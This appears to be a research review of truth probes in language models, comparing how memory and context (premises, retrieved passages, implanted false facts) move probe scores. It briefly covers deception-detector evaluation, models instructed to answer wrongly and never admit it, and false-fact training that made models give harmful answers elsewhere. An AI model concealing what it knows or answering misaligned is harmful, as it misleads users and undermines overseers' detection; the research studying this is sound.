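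The rescaling also helps the model predict y′. After a true pair, it magnifies the rest of the vector more, including the second subject's stored attribute, which makes the prediction more confident.

A model with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, whose embeddings and attention were also trainable, first memorised the pairs, within 1,000 batches. At that stage, it still predicted the correct attribute after false pairs. The truth value became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches, quite abruptly, and the model's confidence after false pairs fell at around the same time. The linear separation of true from false still emerged when only one training example in a thousand was false, but not when all were true.

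Ravfogel and colleagues found the same order in small transformers with up to nine layers, which they trained on pairs of simple factual sentences. They also tested Llama-3-8B, which had ordinary training. It gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Moving its activations along the difference between the average vectors for true and false sentences tended to raise the probability of the correct answer after false sentences.

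Pythia-6.9B has public checkpoints from throughout its training. For this model, the researchers measured how many facts it could complete and how well a linear probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

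Here the two rise together, without a clear break between phases. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because training keeps introducing new facts to a real model. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. Large models may therefore compute truth in some other way. But if their truth directions also depend on a comparison with memory, changing the memory should change the probe's output.

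### One probe, four trained worlds

*Social Priors* tests this on Qwen3-32B. It trains separate copies of the model on four sets of about 12,000 synthetic documents, including news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. All four sets describe the same tasks, but each gives users of AI assistants a different main motive: helping others, advancing their own legitimate goals, completing the task, or exploiting others. The frozen probe, fitted on the unmodified model, scores the claims from all four sets in each copy.

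Each copy's own claims scored higher than the other copies' claims. The four descriptions are mutually exclusive, so at most one can be true of real users, who were the same for every copy. A probe that tracked the world would have favoured the same claim in every copy.

Freezing the probe makes this result easier to interpret, because a probe refitted in each copy might have found a different direction. The frozen probe was fitted on statements about cities and Spanish words, and its AUROC on such statements stayed high in every copy.

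Each model had read its own claims thousands of times, so the probe could have been responding to familiarity. Negation tests this because it keeps most of the familiar wording but reverses the meaning. If the probe responds to meaning, negating a model's own claims should lower their scores, and negating rival claims should raise them. The contrast held in all 12 models, three for each world. The advantage also appeared in a second set of nine different facts per world, so it did not depend on the wording of one claim.

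### Training compared with prompting

Claims about what most users want are probably easy to implant, because the original model is unlikely to have stored much that directly contradicts them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted a wider range of false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, 24 in all, one at a time. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, and others were false but plausible claims about earlier events. The rest were subtle technical errors or blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

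The study compared three methods of instilling a false fact. The first used a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second edited selected weights directly, which rarely produced consistent answers. The third trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported the false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

For each altered model, Slocum and colleagues fitted a new logistic probe on 200 unrelated statements. They then applied it to questions that each had a true answer and an implanted one, and counted how often the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the true answer as false. This happened often for both document training and prompting, except with the most blatant falsehoods.

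The probe's classification flipped both when document training changed the model's memory (M) and when prompting changed only the context (C). To separate the two cases, Slocum and colleagues added a system message saying that the model had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. The probe's scores for the implanted facts fell more in the prompted models than in the trained ones.

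The models' answers changed in a similar way. One implanted fact was that Kansas voters had approved the removal of abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022. After the warning, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment. The trained model repeated that it had passed by 52 to 48 percent. The prompted model's original memory was intact, as it seems to have been for most of the misled witnesses in the misinformation experiments. Prompting a model to play a role also shifts its internal truth representations only partially, according to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*

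Because the warning is itself supplied context, this test measures how easily more context can undo the effect, rather than measuring memory directly. The probe results also depend on the format of the statements. When Slocum and colleagues wrote the claims as chat exchanges, the implanted facts scored only moderately well, and the false versions scored fairly high even in the unmodified model. The probe probably did not generalize well to that format.

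### Traces of the original fact

A stricter test shows that training a false fact into a model usually leaves traces that a probe can detect. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They fitted probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. This time they labelled statements by whether they are true in the world, so an implanted falsehood counted as false.

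These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events.

A probe can therefore separate an implanted falsehood from the truth even when the model repeats the falsehood. It still has to get that information from the weights, which may retain traces of the original fact alongside the new one. Alternatively, the probe may detect traces left by the synthetic documents. The implanted true facts rule out a probe that simply detects anything learned from synthetic text. But when Slocum and colleagues examined one of the probes, they found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, so the probe may partly detect that a fact was presented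 as surprising.

A single label M is too simple for such a model, because the model may give the implanted answer while its weights still contain information about the original one.

This also makes implanted facts less useful for checking whether a probe works. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers cannot assume a model believes a fact just because they trained it on documents asserting it. They have to test for that belief with the same methods they would use for any other. If one of those methods is a truth probe, the implanted fact cannot serve as an independent test of the probe.

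### When the probe and the answer disagree

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts it already had right, such as the result of the Brexit referendum. They measured how much of the original fact survived with

margin = (mean score of true statements − mean score of implanted false statements) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. A positive margin means that the original fact still scores higher.

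After training, all the models gave the false version in their answers, but the margins differed, largely because of how the researchers had produced the training answers. They produced one set by instructing a model to answer incorrectly about the topic and never admit it, and the other by describing a world in which the false fact was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the trained model received only questions and answers. Training on the answers based on a coherent false world mostly pushed the margin below zero, while training on the deliberately wrong answers left more of the original fact in place.

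There is some evidence that the margin measures something real. Training on false facts also made the models give misaligned answers, such as harmful ones, to unrelated questions. Among the models trained on the instructed answers, those with larger margins gave misaligned answers more often. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another, although a fact about Pluto did not fit the pattern. The models' answers about the facts could not have predicted which models would be more misaligned, because all of those answers were false. However, twelve facts are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways.

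Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels, from slightly wrong to absurd. On new questions, the models' written answers were about as wrong as the ones in their training data, but in multiple-choice tests they still preferred the correct answer. Any estimate of M therefore depends on how researchers ask the question. The more wrong the training answers were, the less clearly the truth probe separated similarly wrong answers from correct ones.

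Probes and a model's answers can also disagree without any false training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the two in six base models (not yet trained as assistants) and their post-trained versions. Probes recovered the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered questions about those statements poorly. Post-training fixed the answers. By the middle layers, the change was in the activations at tokens between the statement and the answer. Because these base models had the information but did not use it, a gap between probe and answer is not enough to show that a model is concealing something.

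### Facts the model has wrong or never learned

If truth probes follow memory, errors that a model learned from ordinary text should produce similar probe results to implanted ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues may have found such errors while selecting facts for their study. They tested how well the probe separated true from false statements about 20 candidate facts in the unmodified model. They kept the 12 facts with an AUROC of at least 0.75. The other eight scored 0.4 or below, and they dropped these as cases where the model had learned either the false version or neither version.

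For a single fact, the AUROC shows which way the model leans but not much about how strongly. In principle, it should be near 0.5 if the model has no view and near 0 if it has stored an error. But the statements about a single fact mostly repeat one claim in different words, so even a slight lean towards the false version may reverse nearly all the comparisons and bring the AUROC close to 0. This may be why no candidate fell in the middle.

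The one-layer model suggests that when a fact is missing altogether, the position component is the same whether a familiar attribute is right or wrong. A subject with no stored attribute contributes nothing to the comparison, so any familiar attribute leaves the same remainder. By the earlier arithmetic, the position component is 1/√2.5 = 0.63, between the values for true and false pairs.

A large model can also judge what is plausible. The real events that Slocum and colleagues chose from after the training data ended were mostly surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in December 2024. The false version, in which the uprising failed, was more plausible, and even the unmodified model's answers tended to agree with it. When asked directly about such events, the unmodified model declined to answer about half the time. A truth probe, however, gives every statement a score, and its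 scores for such events may reflect only plausibility. The separate signal that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found for statements that are neither true nor false might help to identify these cases.

Missing knowledge also helps explain why the stricter probes failed on every implanted falsehood about these later events. The model had never learned what really happened, so its weights contained no original fact for a probe to detect.

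## A premise placed before the statement

When a relevant premise comes before a statement, a truth probe's score can reflect the premise as well as the model's memory. Schouten and colleagues tested whether adding a premise changes the score, and whether the change makes logical sense. For example, the claim that New York's days are shortest in December should become more likely after the premise that December falls in New York's winter. A probe that tracked only the model's memory would give the same score with or without the premise.

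The paper first appeared in 2024 and its latest version is from 2025, but the models are old. They are Llama 2 (2023), with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo-7B (2024), with and without training to follow instructions.

### Science questions and unseen pictures

Their first dataset, EntailmentBank, consists of grade-school science questions with short supporting facts. The prompt gives a question with two possible answers, then one or more premises, and finally the hypothesis that a particular answer is correct. The premises support the right answer and count against the wrong one. The models may well have learned many of these facts in training.

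The second dataset, SNLI, comes from descriptions of images. A typical premise is "Four children are playing in some water", with the hypothesis "The children are wet". The prompt describes this as a statement about a picture, but the model receives no picture, so it cannot answer from memory.

The wording of the hypothesis can still reveal the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a simple text classifier can often predict SNLI's labels without seeing the premise. For example, the people who wrote the contradictions often used negation.

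To affirm or deny a sentence, Schouten and colleagues state that it "is correct" or "is incorrect". Adding "not" would be less clear, since "four children are not playing in some water" still suggests that there are four children. The probe reads the activations at the full stop after the hypothesis. It scores the hypothesis once as correct (h⁺) and once as incorrect (h⁻), and the two scores combine into

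p(h) = ½ [1 − p(h⁻) + p(h⁺)].

If the probe gives 0.8 to "correct" and 0.3 to "incorrect", the hypothesis scores 0.75.

Schouten and colleagues trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. They used logistic and difference-of-means probes, CCS, and a new unsupervised method, contrast-consistent reflection. The new method looks for a direction along which the "correct" and "incorrect" versions of each hypothesis are mirror images. It performed about as well as CCS, and its results varied less between training runs.

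The probes trained on hypotheses alone are more informative here. They were not trained to use a premise, so if adding one changes their scores, memory and context must both move the activations along the direction the probes learned.

### Taking the premise at its word

Write p(h; q⁺) for the score after an affirmed premise and p(h; q⁻) for the score after a denied one. The premise effect is

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h).

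The score should be positive for hypotheses that the premise supports and negative for those it contradicts. It is less obvious how the score should respond to a denied premise, because there are two reasonable ways to treat what the prompt asserts.

Suppose a model gives the premise a probability of 0.9. It gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.95 if the premise is true and 0.15 if it is false. A model that takes the prompt at its word should give the hypothesis 0.95 after "the premise is correct" and 0.15 after "the premise is incorrect". Schouten and colleagues call this a conditional belief. A model that relies on its own judgement of the premise should ignore the assertion and give

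0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.87

in both cases. They call this a marginal belief.

By the rules of probability, the marginal belief of 0.87 is also what a perfectly coherent model would give the hypothesis with no premise, so the premise effect would be zero. A premise can change such a model's score only by bringing in something the model had not already used, as a hint does for a student.

In EntailmentBank, only the denied premises can separate belief based on the prompt from belief based on the model's memory, because they put the two in conflict. The affirmed premises are true, so a model that relies on the prompt and one that relies on its own knowledge should both raise the score of the right answer.

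### The four error scores

Schouten and colleagues express each error as a multiple of the premise effect, so that they can compare probes that react more or less strongly. The first two scores use premises that should make no difference:

E1 = |p(h; scrambled premise) − p(h)| / |PE|

E2 = |p(h; unrelated premise) − p(h)| / |PE|

A scrambled premise has every letter replaced at random, as in "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk." For SNLI, an unrelated premise describes a different picture. For EntailmentBank, it is a fact that annotators considered but did not use to support the answer. Some of these facts are still close to the topic. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, one "unrelated" premise mentions clouds and dust blocking light. E1 is therefore the cleaner test on EntailmentBank.

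The other two scores concern denied premises, and both depend on a single ratio,

r = [p(h; q⁻) − p(h)] / [p(h; q⁺) − p(h)],

which compares the effect of denying the premise with that of affirming it. In terms of r, the definitions become

E3 = max(r, 0) and E4 = |1 − r|.

E3 counts an error when denying the premise moves the score in the same direction as affirming it. It is zero for a model that accepts the prompt's affirmation or denial of the premise. E4 counts any difference between the scores after affirming and denying the premise, so it is zero for a model that uses its own assessment of the premise instead. The invented scores below show how E3 and E4 trade off when a hypothesis scores 0.50 alone and 0.80 after an affirmed premise.

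| Score after denied premise | r | E3 | E4 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Own judgement |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | In between |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Denial removes the support |
| 0.20 | −1 | 0 | 2 | Denial counts as contrary evidence |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Wrong on either view |

For any one hypothesis, E3 and E4 add up to at least 1, so no probe can do well on both. A high value of either is not a fault in itself. The last row is the only one that neither kind of belief can explain.

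### What moved the scores on science questions

The premises had a clear effect even on probes that had never seen one in training. These are the results for Llama-2-7B on EntailmentBank, at the layer where each probe was most accurate with affirmed premises:

| | Right answer, premises affirmed | Right answer, premises denied | Wrong answer, premises denied | Wrong answer, premises affirmed | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
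|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, trained without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Difference of means, trained without premises | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Logistic, trained with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Difference of means, trained with premises | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
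| Model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.11 |

Without any premise, the first probe's average score was 0.50 across right and wrong answers together. With affirmed premises, right answers scored 28 points above that average and wrong answers 26 points below it. If the model already knew many of the answers, the right ones started above 0.50 and the wrong ones below it, so the premises changed the scores by less than those amounts.

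The error scores give a rough idea of how much less. An E4 of 1.36 suggests that r is about −0.36 on average. Right answers score 0.78 after affirmed premises and 0.59 after denied ones, so that ratio implies a starting score of about 0.64. The affirmed premises would then have added about 14 points, half the apparent effect. This is only an estimate, because it treats an average of ratios as a ratio of averages, but the logistic probe trained with premises gives the same starting score.

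Comparing affirmed with denied premises avoids this problem, because the hypotheses are the same in both conditions. For the first probe, the difference is 19 points for right answers and 17 for wrong ones. This is good evidence that the probe's direction carries information from the context.

Repeated words alone would not make the probe's scores differ between affirmed and denied premises, because both contain the same words. Repetition is a concern because the premises often name the right answer, and a probe could score that answer higher merely because its words appear twice. For example, one set states that precipitation and infiltration form sinkholes, and the answer to the question is "precipitation and infiltration".

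The model's memory still affects the scores, since right answers scored higher than wrong ones even when the prompt denied the facts supporting the right answers. This does not show that memory would outweigh a prompt that directly contradicted the right answer. Denying that December is in New York's winter removes a reason for choosing December but does not state that June is correct.

The low E3 and high E4 indicate that the activations mostly reflect the premises as the prompt presents them. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was both better than chance and unaffected by premises, so they suggest that the models do not store their prior beliefs fully separately. That may be too strong, because training on hypotheses without premises does not penalise sensitivity to context and could miss a direction that follows memory alone. Training on examples where memory and context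 conflict would be a better way to look for such a direction.

### Scrambled premises

The E1 of 1.04 means that random letters changed the first probe's scores about as much as relevant facts did. The larger Llama did worse, with 1.80 for scrambled premises and 1.45 for unrelated ones. Schouten and colleagues conclude that current truth probes do not justify saying that these models have beliefs.

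The ratios may exaggerate the problem. When an answer is already in the model's memory, the score is near its limit and a relevant premise can hardly change it. Suppose relevant premises move the scores of three hypotheses by 0.40, 0.40 and 0.05, while scrambled premises move each by 0.10. The ratios of scrambled to relevant effects are 0.25, 0.25 and 2. Their mean is 0.83, although the relevant premises moved the scores almost three times as far on average. Schouten and colleagues use trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values. This reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

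E1 and E2 also don't measure the direction of score changes. They would look the same whether scrambled premises pushed some scores up and others down or pulled all of them towards 0.5. The relevant premises moved scores in a consistent direction, and the first probe was 93 percent accurate when they were included.

Training with premises lowered the error score, E1, to 0.52 because relevant premises now moved the probe's scores about twice as far. The probe apparently became no less responsive to scrambled premises. By the same rough estimate as before, these moved the scores by about 14 or 15 points in both logistic probes.

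The problem may come partly from the models. Their own answers had an E1 of 0.96, so nonsense affected their output as well as the probes. *How Context Shapes Truth* reports the somewhat more encouraging result that, in most cases, relevant context changes the geometry of truth representations more than random context does.

### Denied descriptions of pictures

SNLI removes memory of the answer as a factor in the comparison, but the results show a different weakness. The logistic probe trained with premises on Llama-2-7B gave supported hypotheses an average of 0.93 when the description was presented in the prompt as correct and 0.77 when it was presented as incorrect. For contradicted hypotheses, the averages were 0.06 and 0.22. The average without a premise was 0.51, and E3 was 0.63, so denying a description typically moved the score in the same direction as affirming it, about 60 percent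 as far.

On the science questions, a result like this could mean that the model's memory outweighed the prompt, but here the model has no memory of the picture. The probe is probably responding partly to the mere mention of the description. Begg's participants similarly rated statements they had heard from known liars as truer than new ones.

Some of the effect has a more charitable explanation. A person who hears that "four children are playing in some water" is an incorrect description might guess that some detail is wrong, such as the number of children, in which case the children could still be wet.

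That explanation does not account for the logistic probe trained without premises, which gave supported hypotheses 0.67 after affirmed descriptions and 0.75 after denied ones. The last row of the invented table shows the same pattern. Schouten and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned the wording patterns that reveal SNLI's labels. But it classified 85 percent of hypotheses correctly when the affirmed descriptions were present, so it relied on more than those patterns.

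### Moving the premise itself

These comparisons change the text of the prompt, which could affect a hypothesis in many ways. To test whether the truth direction plays a part, Schouten and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the premise's activations. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" along the direction of a probe trained with premises. They applied the shift at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, then used the same direction to score the hypothesis that followed.

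Supported hypotheses scored lower after the shift and contradicted ones scored higher, as they should if the premise had become less credible. Supported hypotheses changed the most, by about ten points.

Because the two kinds of hypothesis moved in opposite directions, the model must have combined the premise's position on the truth direction with some information about how the two sentences relate. If attention had only copied the shift from the premise to the later tokens, both kinds would have moved the same way.

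Ten points is a modest effect. In the same model, replacing "correct" with "incorrect" lowered the difference-of-means probe's score for right answers by 28 points, from 0.86 to 0.58. Most of a denial's influence may therefore work through other mechanisms, though a longer shift or different layers might have captured more of it.

Although all the shifts had the same length, those along the logistic direction had less effect than those along the difference-of-means direction or the one from contrast-consistent reflection. Marks and Tegmark had also found the logistic direction less effective in this model when they tested single statements.

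### Instruction tuning

After instruction tuning, the balance in the later layers of OLMo-7B shifted towards E4 errors, and the scores depended much more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, which would fit training that rewards following the user.

They fitted separate probes to the two versions of OLMo, so the probes might have found different directions. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the truth directions of base and post-trained models were very similar in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

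Tuning could have produced the same result by improving the model's understanding of the word "incorrect" rather than by increasing its trust in the prompt. If the base model tended to overlook the denial, affirmed and denied premises would have had similar effects, and tuning would have separated them. This is a serious possibility because Laubrock found that post-training fixed several base models' answers about negated statements. Testing false premises that the prompt affirms would help tell the two explanations apart, since accepting them requires trust in the prompt but not an understanding of negation.

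In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on newer models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, but measured answers instead of probe scores. Their prompts contradicted facts the models had learned, for instance by saying that Lionel Messi plays basketball. When the false claim was a single short sentence, tuned models followed it much less often than base models did. When it was part of a fuller passage about Messi's supposed basketball career, nearly all the models followed it.

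| Share of answers that followed the false claim | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, short sentence | 68% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fuller passage | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, short sentence | 65% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, fuller passage | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 4B, short sentence | 87% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fuller passage | 100% | 99% |

Instruction tuning therefore does not make models treat every statement in a prompt as true. The premises in EntailmentBank are short sentences, like those the tuned models usually rejected in this test. A model might still represent a premise as true within the prompt and then answer from memory, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. But one pair of 7-billion-parameter models is weak evidence for a general claim about tuning, and the explanation in terms of negation seems at least as good.

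### Conditional scores in newer models

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) put the premise and the statement into one sentence, "Given x, P." They trained probes on such sentences in 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. The probes classify each sentence as true, false or neither, and a sentence with a false premise counts as neither.

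These rules limit which probabilities are consistent with each other. "Given x, P" can be true only if P is true, so its probability of being true should never exceed that of P alone. The probability that "Given x, P" is "neither" should be at least the probability that x is false. For every model and topic, the probes satisfied all such constraints exactly on at most 0.21 percent of pairs. The violations were mostly small, however. The typical correction was 1.5 percentage points per probability for statements about cities, 5.2 for medical uses of drugs and 6.2 for word definitions.

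Dies and colleagues then measured how stable each belief is when another statement is placed before it. They paired every statement P that the probe classed as true with every other statement x on the same topic that the probe did not class as false. The stability of P is the share of these pairs in which "Given x, P" scores higher than the lowest-scoring statement the probe classed as true on its own. The median model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses.

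Most of these premises should make no difference, because one city's location rarely tells us where another is. Yet about one premise in eight pushed a statement about a city below the threshold. Irrelevant context therefore still affects probes on newer and larger models, even when their training includes conditionals.

The measure is also somewhat related to behaviour. Dies and colleagues paired statements that had similar scores on their own but different stability, then had a user challenge the model's answer three times. The model's confidence moved more for the less stable statements in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, but the difference was clearly above zero in only 11. The stability values depend on how the conditional probabilities are estimated. A second method pushed the values towards 1, though the two methods' rankings of the statements were positively correlated.

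## A retrieved passage that agrees or disagrees with memory

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt. These passages are usually much longer than a one-sentence premise, and they may agree with what the model learned in training or contradict it. *How Context Shapes Truth*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, measures how such passages change the activations that separate true answers from false ones.

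### Truth vectors with and without a passage

The researchers gave a model four prompts for each claim. Two told it to support the claim and two told it to refute the claim, and one prompt in each pair included a relevant passage. They saved the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the model began its answer. They then labelled the answers by the ground truth, so supporting a true claim and refuting a false one both counted as true.

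At a given layer, the truth vector of a claim is the difference between the activations for its true and false answers. Each claim has one truth vector without the passage (nc, for "no context") and one with it (c):

v_nc = a(true, nc) − a(false, nc)

v_c = a(true, c) − a(false, c)

Two measures compare their directions and lengths:

θ = arccos[ v_c · v_nc / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_nc‖) ]

R = ‖v_c‖² / ‖v_nc‖²

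If θ is 0°, the passage has left the direction unchanged. At 90° the two vectors are orthogonal, and at 180° the passage has reversed the direction. An R above 1 means the true and false answers lie further apart with the passage than without it. The researchers calculated both measures for each claim, then averaged them over each dataset.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions. Without the passage, the true answer is at (3, 1) and the false one at (1, 1), so v_nc = (2, 0). With the passage, they are at (4, 3) and (2, 1), so v_c = (2, 2). The angle between the two vectors is 45° and R is 8/4 = 2.

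Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would turn these vectors into (−2, 0) and (−2, −2), leaving the angle and the ratio unchanged. The ground truth has no effect on either measure, so random labels would have produced identical results, as long as each claim kept its label in both conditions.

θ and R describe the difference between preparing to support a claim and preparing to refute it. Some of that difference may reflect whether the model represents the claim as true, but much of it probably comes from the instruction about which answer to write.

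### How far the passages turned the vector

The study covers four instruction-tuned models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Mistral Nemo (12 billion). The claims come in eight subsets. Three contain fact-checked claims about geography, politics and science, and one pairs claims about films with plot synopses. Two concern whether a bill is relevant to a company, where the claim describes one and the passage describes the other. The last two come from ConflictQA, a dataset of passages that either agree with a model's memory or contradict it.

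In all four models, the angle was close to 90° in the early layers. Unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal, so this does not mean that the passage had overturned anything. The angle then fell sharply, reaching its minimum near layer 15 in Llama and Mistral and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. Even there it stayed above zero, so the two vectors never pointed in exactly the same direction. In later layers the angle mostly levelled off, but in Llama, Mistral and Qwen it rose again for the political claims and for passages that contradicted memory.

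Contradicting passages turned the vector further than agreeing ones. They were also longer, averaging 82 words against 51, and length alone might turn the vector. The researchers also replaced each passage with irrelevant text of the same number of words, which helps control for length. The table shows how many degrees further the real passages turned the vector in the final layer than two kinds of control text did.

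| Model | Contradicts memory, vs random letters | Agrees with memory, vs random letters | Contradicts memory, vs random Wikipedia text | Agrees with memory, vs random Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.4 | +2.0 | +18.1 | −7.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | +15.0 | +0.5 | +16.2 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | +7.0 | −4.1 | −0.5 | −7.9 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +2.3 | −3.1 | +4.9 | +1.7 |

In every model, the contradicting passages turned the vector further than the agreeing ones did, relative to their controls. The difference is 20 to 25 degrees in Llama but only 3 to 5 in SmolLM. A negative number means that irrelevant text turned the vector further than the real passage did. In Qwen, even a contradicting passage turned the vector no further than random Wikipedia text did.

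The researchers used the part of ConflictQA generated with GPT-4, so the "memory" in these two subsets is GPT-4's. They caution that the much smaller models they studied may lack the same knowledge. A passage labelled as contradicting memory creates no conflict if the model being studied has no stored answer, or has one that agrees with the passage. Such cases would probably make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

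The researchers also kept only the claims for which a model followed the instructions on all four prompts. Llama followed them only 51 percent of the time with contradicting passages and 41 percent with agreeing ones, so about half the claims or more dropped out. All four models complied less often when the passage agreed with memory. A likely reason is that both memory and the passage then contradict the false answer, which makes the model less likely to write it. If so, the remaining claims are the ones on which the model was least confident.

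### Irrelevant text turns the vector too

The full set of controls had five kinds of text: random letters, random words, grammatical nonsense, random Wikipedia paragraphs, and passages belonging to other claims in the same dataset. Testing each kind on four models and eight subsets gave 160 comparisons. In the two larger models, the relevant passage turned the vector significantly further than the control in 51 of 80 comparisons. In the two smaller models, it did so in only 11 of 80, 8 of which involved passages that contradicted memory.

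The relevant passage had a significantly larger effect on the angle, the length or both in 143 of the 160 comparisons, and in 128 after a strict correction for the number of tests. This is a better result than for the angle alone, but some improvement is expected when a comparison can qualify on either measure.

*How Context Shapes Truth* suggests that smaller models register a passage's relevance through vector length because their activations have fewer dimensions, which leaves less room for separate directions. This explanation is a guess based on two smaller and two larger models, each from a different developer.

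The changes in length were mostly small. In the final layer, the average R ranged from 0.85 to 1.34. The highest value was for Llama with agreeing passages, and contradicting passages gave 1.20 for the same model. The formula squares the lengths, so an R of 1.34 corresponds to a vector only about 16 percent longer. Averaging ratios also gives increases more weight than equivalent decreases. If R is 2 for one claim and 0.5 for another, the average is 1.25, even though one vector grew by the same factor as the other shrank.

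The legal subsets did not follow the general pattern. For Llama, random letters turned the vector about 10 degrees further than the relevant company description did. The researchers note that the legal passages are very hard to read and suspect the models could not extract much from them.

### What a turn means for a frozen probe

A large angle between a claim's vectors with and without the passage does not show that the model's verdict has changed. Suppose the vector has three components: the instructed answer, whether that answer matches the model's own verdict, and anything else the passage affects. Without a passage, the vector is (2, 1, 0). If a contradicting passage reverses the model's verdict, the vector becomes (2, −1, 0), a turn of 53°. If the model keeps its verdict but registers the conflict in some other way, the vector might become (2, 1, 3), which is also a turn of 53°.

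A frozen truth probe that reads the second component would reverse its ranking in the first case and keep its score in the second case. The larger turn for contradicting passages is therefore compatible with a probe that follows either memory or the prompt. To tell which it follows, researchers would have to fit a probe on prompts without passages and apply it to prompts with contradicting passages. The study does not report such a test.

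It does include a steering experiment in which the truth labels matter. The researchers added the difference-of-means direction between true and false answers to the activations for new claims. With passages in the prompt, adding it switched every answer in Llama, Mistral and SmolLM. In Qwen, it switched every answer when the passage agreed with memory but only 11 percent of answers when the passage contradicted it.

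This direction clearly influences what most of these models write. It may partly be a direction for "yes" and "no", because a dataset can fully separate truth from those answers only if it has as many true claims as false ones. The researchers also extracted and tested each direction on the same dataset, so the result does not show that one direction works both with and without a passage.

One proposed use for the angle is to flag retrieved passages that conflict with the model's memory. It helps that the angle needs no truth labels, since a working system has none. But the system would need a baseline for each model. In Qwen, a conflict would look the same as an irrelevant passage.

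### Plain-fact probes on passages and summaries

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, did apply frozen probes to prompts that contain passages. They trained four types of probe on short factual statements, such as "The salmon is a fish", and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B in three tasks:

- SciQ has science questions with a supporting passage. One asks what to call compounds that can accept electrons, and offers "oxidants", "antioxidants" and two other answers.
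- BoolQ has yes-no questions about a passage, for example whether ethanol takes more energy to make than it produces.
- XSum has news articles, each with a true or a false summary.

The probes scored each candidate answer or summary after the model had read the passage. Bao and colleagues concluded that the probes transfer to both the questions and the summaries, but they show the AUROCs only as bar charts, without exact values. Elsewhere in the paper they count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low bar.

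They do give figures for a quiz without passages, in which the best of the four probes filtered the model's own answers. Of all the answers, 55.3 percent were correct. The probe accepted 80.3 percent of them, and 64.1 percent of those it accepted were correct. That works out to accepting about 93 percent of the right answers and 65 percent of the wrong ones, so the probe was a fairly weak filter even when there was no passage to mislead it.

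Bao and colleagues recognise that agreeing with a passage is different from being factually correct, because a model can follow a false passage. But their tasks do not separate the two. The passages in SciQ and BoolQ support the correct answer, which the model may also know from training. A probe can then rank the answers perfectly whether it mainly follows memory or the passage, as with probes A and B in the worked example. It could do so even if the passage did not affect its scores.

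None of the test conditions removed the passage or changed what it claimed. If the SciQ passage were changed to call the electron-accepting compounds antioxidants, a probe that tracks the model's memory should still score "oxidants" higher, while one that tracks the passage should score "antioxidants" higher.

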